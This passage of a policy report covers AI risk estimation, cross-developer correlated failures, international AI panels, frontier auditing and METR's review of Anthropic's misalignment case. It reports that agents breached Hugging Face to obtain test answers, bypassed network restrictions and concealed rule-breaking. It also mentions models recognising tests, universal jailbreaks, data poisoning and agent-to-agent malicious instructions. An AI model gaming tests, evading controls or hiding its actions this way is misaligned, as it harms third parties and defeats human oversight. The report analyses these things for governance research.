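| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time and past attacks |
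| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Separate range for each step | Chances for each step, multiplied together |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Mainly a survey by Sophos, a security company |

With ransom and recovery together rounded to $0.8 million, the expected damage is:

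10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Even a single input, such as the number of gangs, requires a lot of judgement. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 were large, skilled gangs, that 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, and that 32 both stole and encrypted data. They then applied the share of attacks that begin with a software flaw, about 29%, which left roughly ten gangs. Each step is reasonable, but modest changes to several at once would double or halve the result.

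The model calculates the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps, such as gaining access, moving through the network and encrypting the files. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. This makes the result sensitive to small improvements across the steps. Ten steps that each work 76% of the time give an overall success rate of about 6.4%. If AI raised each step to 80%, the overall rate would be 10.7%, about two-thirds higher.

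To estimate how AI changes the inputs, Murray and colleagues next asked cybersecurity experts how each input would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. This one scenario could require 50 such estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

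A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It repeatedly drew a value for each input from the range an expert gave and multiplied the values together, producing a range of results instead of one total. With the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates put yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a difference of about 200 times. With AI that could solve every task in both sets of tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Today's models are probably much closer to the second case.

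The peak of the first range is about $103 million, close to the $102 million total without AI. The two figures are calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result in a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The nine human experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, and they expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

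Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk even fell with the AI of October 2025, which they attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. They also assume that attackers can get past a model's safeguards and that companies adopt no new defences, so their estimates will be too high if safeguards work or defenders adapt quickly.

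Developers can supply only a little of the information needed for an assessment like this one. Their capability reports would supply the test scores, but the number of gangs has to come from police and security companies, and the cost of recovery from victims or their insurers. An international body that received only developers' reports could not do this calculation even for ransomware, which is one of the better-documented risks.

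### How far to trust the numbers

Most developers test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level, but they don't estimate the risk itself. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can then say how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. They also argue that numbers help experts find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may never discover that one assumes ten gangs and the other forty. If they state their numbers, they can see the difference and look for better data on gangs.

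The Code accepts both qualitative and quantitative estimates of risk. A developer can give a score such as "moderate", place the risk in a grid as "unlikely" but "high impact", or give a percentage range for its probability and a range in euros for the damage. This flexibility makes sense for a single developer, which may have good data on one risk and almost none on another. But it makes the reports hard to combine, because one company's "moderate" can't be added to another's 1%.

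Assessors can also update a numerical estimate as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's degree of belief and revise it in the light of new results. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model can break into a company network unaided. They have a test that flags 80% of models that can do this and 10% of models that can't. If the test flags the new model, the chance rises to:

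(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47%

The experts' starting figure of 10% may be wrong, but anyone who prefers 5% or 20% can redo the calculation and see how much the result changes.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, explain that such estimates are hard to make with confidence because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. Evidence that AI helps with some hacking tasks, for example, does not show how many more attacks a country will suffer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which generally favours numerical limits, applied the same kind of risk model to biology and found too little evidence to support a number.

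Even a sound method can also produce a range too wide to show whether a risk is tolerable. A government that would tolerate $500 million of ransomware damage a year could not tell from an estimate of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion whether the risk is above or below that limit. Officials may be tempted to drop the range and quote the figure in the middle, which would be worse than having no number.

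Numerical estimates seem most useful for harms that happen often enough to check the forecasts. Ransomware gangs attack every month, so an assessor can compare last year's estimate with what happened and correct the inputs. There is no such record for loss of control, so a written argument that critics can challenge step by step is probably more informative to a government than a percentage. The assessor should still add a rough range, because a minister who hears only that the risk is "low" cannot tell whether that means one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

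### Deciding how much risk is too much

Under the Code, each developer sets its own measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four required risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also states which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI's "High" rating for AI self-improvement is one such tier.

Tiers of this kind measure a model's capabilities, which indicate its danger only indirectly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, without stating the likelihood or severity of harm. A model poses different risks if the developer lets anyone download it than if only a thousand vetted researchers can use it, but its capability tier doesn't change.

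Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. A developer that compares its model with what people can do without AI will find a larger increase than one that compares it with models already on sale. The second comparison can hide a steady rise. If five successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the best existing model, every report will show a small increase, while the total risk will have risen by 61%.

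States once planned to set common limits themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The United States, Britain, India and Japan were among them, but China was not. Their statement gave examples of capabilities that might count, such as evading human oversight or helping non-state groups to develop chemical or biological weapons, but it set no thresholds. The sixteen companies that promised risk assessments at the summit also promised to set their own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

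Companies have produced more under this plan than governments have. Several developers published frameworks with thresholds. The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no risk thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. No shared set of thresholds appears to have followed. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was still comparing individual companies' definitions to propose a common one, and the EU had left the choice of tiers to developers.

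*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would define the limits for misuse by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. It treats automated AI research separately. Expected harm would let governments compare a cyber risk with a biological one if they had the data, but it equates a certain loss of $1 billion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. Most countries with a frontier developer could absorb a $1 billion loss, while a $1 trillion loss would be an economic disaster. A better limit would set a maximum probability for each level of damage, with much lower probabilities for the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

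### Adding up across developers

Suppose five developers each report a 0.5% chance that their models will cause a severe event in the coming year, and a government considers 0.5% acceptable. All five reports pass, but the government still does not know the overall chance of a severe event, because that depends on whether the models would fail for the same reasons.

If the causes are independent, the chance that no developer has an event is 0.995 multiplied by itself five times, or about 97.5%. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

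1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

If instead all the risk comes from one flaw that all five models share, the chance of an event stays at 0.5%, but all five fail together. The truth probably lies between these extremes. The middle row of the table assumes that a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw.

| Cause of failure | At least one developer fails | All five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5% a year, or once in 40 years | About 3 in a trillion |
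| One-fifth shared | 2.1% a year, or once in 48 years | 0.1% a year, or once in 1,000 years |
| Fully shared | 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years | 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years |

The five reports are the same in every row, and so is the average number of failures, at one every 40 years. With a shared flaw, however, all five failures happen together, once every 200 years on average. The damage differs because customers may be able to move to the other four developers if only one service fails. Suppose one failure would cost $10 billion and a failure of all five would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is then about $250 million a year if the causes are independent and $1 billion a year if they are shared.

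*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, lists several shared causes of failure that could affect every developer. Someone could plant corrupted data that ends up in many companies' training sets. A single prompt, called a "universal jailbreak", could defeat the safeguards on every developer's models. A malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent, and almost all agents may depend on the same protocol for connecting to other software. Agents from different companies could also cause problems when they interact, even if each works properly alone. Hacker and colleagues likewise treat simultaneous failures across several models as a form of systemic risk, separate from the widespread use of one model.

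Some of these risks are smaller than they look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup ready with another provider, which protects them if one provider has an outage. The backup does not help if both models have the same flaw.

The problem is worst when many agents run on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between their failures close to one, meaning that if one fails, the others almost certainly will. A bank with 100 such agents should therefore add up their risks in full rather than assume that only a few will fail at once, as it might with 100 unrelated borrowers.

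Using models from several providers may not do enough to reduce the risk of correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated financial markets. When the agents received misleading information, their errors moved together and were five to seven times as large as in a comparison with random noise alone. Adding models from other providers did not remove the main cause, which the paper identifies as assumptions the models share. Real markets have features that could make the effect stronger or weaker, and the experiments did not test how it changes with the number of agents. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat models from different providers as independent safeguards.

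To assess shared causes, a government would need to compare information across developers, which the Code's reports are not designed for. Each developer could list its data suppliers, cloud providers, key software and the outside models it uses for training or monitoring. An assessor could then look for entries that appear on several lists. The combined list would have to stay secret, because an attacker could use it to find where to do the most damage. A testing body with access to all five models could also try the same jailbreak on each. If it worked on every model, the government would have direct evidence that at least some of the risk is shared.

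The estimates can also share the same error. If all five developers arrived at 0.5% using similar tests, and models can recognise those tests, then five reassuring reports are not much stronger evidence than one. For misuse, adding up the reports could instead overstate the risk by counting the same harm several times. The ten gangs in the ransomware scenario could use any of the five models, so five developers might each report the damage from the same attacks.

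### What society could absorb

Two countries could face the same chance of an AI failure but suffer very different amounts of harm from it. Financial regulators have long considered how much harm a failure would cause when they judge which institutions are systemically important. In October 2025, the FSB published indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI in finance (FSB, 2025). It suggests measuring banks' dependence on outside AI providers in four respects. The same measures would make sense for other sectors.

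| Indicator | A question for a bank | A question for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would payments stop if the AI service did? | Could staff still treat emergencies? |
| Concentration | How many banks use the same provider? | How many hospitals in the region use it? |
| Substitutability | How long would a switch to another provider take? | Have staff practised working without it? |
| Systemic relevance | Would the failure spread to other banks? | Could neighbouring hospitals take the patients? |

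Concentration is hard to see. For example, three hospitals may buy record-keeping tools from three different suppliers that all send their work to the same model. The FSB's case study describes a supply chain with several layers, so asking hospitals only for their supplier's name would miss this shared dependence. Detecting it would require information from the hospitals and every supplier in the chain.

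Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, raised the subject with the G20's finance ministers in a letter published on 31 August 2026. According to the FSB's summary (2026), the most immediate concern is that frontier AI will make cyberattacks worse. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the letter says firms should be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. Supervisors can test this ability without knowing how likely an attack is.

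The letter also describes how AI could harm the economy even if every model works as intended. AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in each other, so losses at one could spread to the others and then across markets and borders. Investors who have borrowed to buy highly valued AI shares could make a fall in prices worse. A capability report would not cover these risks, but a report on investment and compute contracts could help regulators see the links between companies.

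#### Where finance is a poor guide

Banks have decades of records on loans that went bad, but there are no comparable records of severe AI events. To confirm from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a developer's yearly risk was below 0.5%, a regulator would need about 600 years of operation without a severe event. Five developers could together supply that in 120 years if their risks were independent, but it would take longer if they were not.

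The models would also have changed long before then. A developer may replace its best model several times a year, whereas a bank's mortgage book changes little from one quarter to the next, and a clean record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Dependence on AI is also changing quickly. According to OECD figures that Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so a survey of who relies on which AI systems can soon be out of date.

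Another difference is that regulators can make a bank hold capital to cover its losses, and the damage from a bank failure is mostly money. A developer could hold capital or buy insurance against lawsuits, but neither would restore a failed power grid. The finance indicators are useful for AI because they measure how exposed people are, but banks' methods for calculating probabilities transfer much less well.

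#### Preparing without a forecast

Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers that puts resilience ahead of prediction. Governments would reduce society's weak points, limit how far a harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for three days is better prepared for an outage, whether the cause is a cyberattack, a faulty model or a bankrupt supplier, and its managers do not need to know which is most likely.

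This approach still requires priorities, since no government can prepare every institution for everything. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable group, and developers and public authorities the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Those most exposed therefore have the least control over the cause, which is a good reason to send them warnings as well as collect reports.

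Resilience also works much better for some of the Code's four required risks than for others. Offline backups can make a ransomware attack a short disruption rather than a disaster, and governments can organise them now. Stockpiles and fast vaccine production would reduce deaths from an engineered virus but could not prevent the earliest ones. If a model escaped its developer's control and kept copying itself to new machines, recovery might never become possible. For risks like these, governments have to rely mostly on prevention, which means relying on much weaker risk estimates than they have for ransomware.

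## International scientific assessments

Most governments lack the staff to produce even a rough risk estimate of their own. They can instead read a scientific assessment, in which a panel of experts reviews the available evidence and writes a single account of it. Two such panels now cover AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government supports, and the other belongs to the United Nations.

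In an international scientific assessment, experts agree on a scope, divide it into chapters, read the published studies and decide how far to trust each one. This is most useful when the studies disagree. The UN panel, for example, read American data showing that employment had fallen by roughly 15%, relative to other workers, among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs or wages. A minister who had seen only one of these studies could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The panel took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

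Neither panel can make a developer hand over anything. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that refuses, whereas a panel mostly reads what companies, testers and academics have already published. If no developer has published how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one, a panel can point out that this information is missing but can't supply it.

### The International AI Safety Report

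The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

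More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, an advisory panel and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisers, but the writers decide which comments to accept, so no government can veto any of the text. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, although many of the writers work at American universities.

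The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than METR's time horizon, which requires success only half the time. They call progress "jagged" because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still failed at simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

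The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report judges that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas.

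The assessments' findings on safeguards are mixed. Harmful answers had become harder to get from models, but users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of their commitments were voluntary. Models had become better at recognising when they were being tested.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean risk that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It classifies job losses and weaker critical thinking as systemic risks, but cyberattacks as malicious use. The EU's Code of Practice instead includes cyberattacks among the four systemic risks that providers must assess, so anyone who combines the two documents will have to reclassify the risks.

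Under their own rule, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting rules are a fairly good answer to this dilemma. They produce some of the missing evidence, and a government can repeal them without much loss if the danger turns out to be small.

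### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regions, with two each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

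The panel must give governments an annual report and can add shorter "thematic briefs" when needed. Its work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, which leaves a large gap for any government that mainly worries about how a rival's armed forces will use AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Much of it concerns how unevenly AI is distributed among countries. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

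The panel also describes the evidence dilemma, but puts more emphasis on the danger that clear evidence will come too late to act on. The evidence comes late partly because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", unlike in aviation or medicine, where outsiders check safety.

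It also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A government that adopts a reporting rule should therefore decide in advance how it will tell whether the rule is working, for instance by counting how often reports lead officials to act.

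At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before release. At the time, the US Department of Commerce had only just let Anthropic restore two models, 18 days after forcing the company to disable them worldwide in June. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations.

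### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel's first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came out on 21 September. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control:

- an AI system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended;
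- it is capable enough to pursue that goal;
- its environment allows it to.

In the breach, the agents sought the answers to a test they were supposed to solve, had the hacking skills to go after them, and worked in a network whose restrictions they could bypass. Bengio said that researchers had long warned about this combination and that it had now occurred in a real system rather than a laboratory. Of the three conditions, the network is probably the easiest to fix. Developers won't give up capable models, and nobody yet knows how to rule out the kind of goal these agents pursued.

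The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that today's training can produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. Better network security would have helped in July, but it may not be enough against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It offers options drawn from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than recommendations. It also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for international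 reporting.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. In September, the UN panel said that the conditions for one had come together. This apparent change of view is partly due to different definitions. The February report reserves the term for AI systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which does not fit a breach that Hugging Face managed to stop. The UN brief uses a much broader definition, which covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Two panels that share a chair could reasonably be expected to agree on one definition.

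#### Misalignment or negligence?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a company's failure as a scientific puzzle. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would start with legal liability, which does not depend on disputed claims about catastrophe. They also criticise the brief for describing agents as if they had motives, despite its disclaimer about such language.

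*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) made a similar point earlier, criticizing the panel's July report for a definition of AI that describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them.

The critics are right that OpenAI made the important choices. It switched off safeguards, and its staff missed warnings. But there is still a technical problem. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut because its training and instructions pushed it towards one is roughly what researchers mean by a misaligned agent. The brief also discusses liability, but warns that it can be hard to prove what caused the harm and that some losses would be too large for one company to cover. A court could make OpenAI pay for the damage to Hugging Face without finding out whether another developer's agents would do the same thing, which governments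 also need to know.

### Who pays, and who has an interest

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the panel assesses. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Two months earlier, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden had raised the general problem in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the July report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of members' interests. They added that this is not evidence of capture. They want the panel to be at least as open as Tech Policy Press, which published their article and discloses in a note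 underneath that it has received money from Omidyar.

The panel has some protection from outside influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. These rules address outside instructions, but a financial interest can influence someone who has received no instructions.

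Ties to funders do not show that anybody softened a finding, and the brief on the breach was critical of OpenAI. A subtler effect on the choice of topics is harder to rule out. Tucker and colleagues observe that the July report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research agendas of some prominent members, and less attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. They accept those members' integrity but want the panel to explain how it ranked its subjects. They also want itemised declarations of interests and a standing committee that could require a member to sit out a discussion, both of which seem reasonable and inexpensive.

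The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and up to three people with industry ties in each working group. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would be stricter, but the compromise makes sense because people who work for developers have much of the knowledge about unreleased models. The UN's actual panel includes members from the private sector.

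### Two panels reading the same evidence

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least two more people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. To limit the duplication, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. The UN panel covers both those subjects and the frontier, so the two still overlap.

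The UN panel's assessment is often not independent of the International AI Safety Report. Some duplication is harmless, and a second opinion can be valuable if it is independent, but the panel cites the report for both the evidence dilemma and the finding that safety depends on developers' goodwill. A government should count the two as roughly one source when they agree on these points.

Both also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, for its own claims about capabilities. The panel could reply that little other evidence is available, and that its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving draws on METR, which is not a developer. It could still label each important figure with who produced it and whether outsiders could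 access the underlying data.

The panel based its September brief on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It published the brief less than four weeks after METR released its findings, which is very fast for a UN body. If Hugging Face had said nothing publicly, or OpenAI had refused METR access, the panel would have had little to write about.

Mandatory reports could give the panels more evidence, but only if the scientists could use them. A scientific panel has to show its evidence so that others can check its reasoning, and it can't do that with a confidential report on an unreleased model. Governments could instead release combined or delayed figures, such as the range of time horizons across all developers six months earlier, though figures that old would understate what the newest models can do.

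#### Out of date on arrival

In its launch press release, the UN describes the panel as "designed to move with the technology". Keeping up is difficult even for a fast panel. In July, the panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase per year. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is already faster than that range. The evidence in the latest International AI Safety Report is now a year old.

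Annual reports are therefore a poor way to learn what the newest model can do. They are better for findings that change slowly, such as which kinds of safeguard tend to fail or how well test results predict behaviour in real use. Thematic briefs can cover some of the faster developments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*.

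### The climate panel

The usual model for international scientific assessment bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The IPCC published the synthesis reports of its last two completed assessments in November 2014 and March 2023.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
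|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the final text | Chair and writers | Panel members | Scientists for the chapters; governments for the summary |
| Can a government block a sentence? | No | No | Yes, in the summary |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year | More than eight years between the last two syntheses |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken the text, and Tucker and colleagues call it the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. But it also makes findings awkward for governments to dismiss, because their own delegates approved them. Neither AI panel has that advantage, so the American government can ignore the UN panel's report without contradicting anything it has signed.

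Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that panels like the UN's need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and report preparation. The resolution behind the UN's AI panel left the panel's procedures open because governments couldn't agree on more. The open procedures help explain why the panel could publish so quickly and why it had no settled answer to questions about its members' interests.

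Leaving governments out of the drafting does not remove the pressure to compromise. Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report mostly gives points members broadly share. A government preparing for unlikely disasters needs to know what the more worried members think and how many of them there are. The IPCC partly addresses this by using fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The AI panels could do the same where they have enough evidence, and publish the competing views where they don't.

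Eight years is too long to wait for a summary on AI, but governments could approve a short one each year while scientists kept sole control of the briefs. The Oxford proposal was a partial step towards this, with reports twice a year, extra reports on urgent topics, and drafts published as soon as a working group had approved them. It would be hard to keep governments from influencing the briefs, especially when a brief was about a company in their own country.

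## Checking whether reports are true

Most of the information in an international reporting system would start as companies' reports about themselves. A government can order a company in its own country to open its files and can punish it for lying. The government's main difficulty is finding people who can understand the files. It has no such power over another state. It can use only what the other state agrees to show and what is visible from outside, and it has to allow for the possibility that the other side is cheating with the resources of a state.

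### Auditing a company

Financial auditors read a company's private accounts and tell the public whether its published figures are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside experts do the same for AI developers' claims about safety and security.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a study of one part can mislead. A developer might protect its public service well but keep its model weights on poorly guarded servers. An auditor who looked only at the public service would miss this, and a thief could run the stolen weights without the service's protections. Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Interviews with staff could reveal, for example, that managers often waive a safety review required for every internal model.

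The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with deeper access than the one before. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Access | What an auditor can establish | What an auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, with misuse filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Anything the company conceals; its other models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
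| AAL-2, moderate | Months with parts of the models' internals, samples of training logs, compute records and staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years with all models and training data, and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered hardware or monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
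| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are good for finding mistakes, and the other two are meant to find lies. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says about anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get.

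Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. A government that suspects a developer of deliberate deception therefore can't yet hire an auditor who could rule deception out.

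Several million dollars a year is a small expense for a frontier developer, but it matters who pays, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. Findings would also lapse once the assumptions behind them stopped holding, which could happen within days of an audit if the developer changed the model.

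### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the kind of document such an auditor would check. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims to support the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

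Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material Anthropic left out of the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

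A model that can't carry out a long covert operation is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals are. The evidence for the safeguards was weaker. Examples in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That last point may be the most serious, because if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report's conclusion is weak evidence that the models it covers are safe.

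Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's arguments may share a weakness. Anthropic rates unnoticed, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which it thinks makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments that each halved the odds would together cut them sixteenfold, but four that shared a weakness might lower them little more than one would. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

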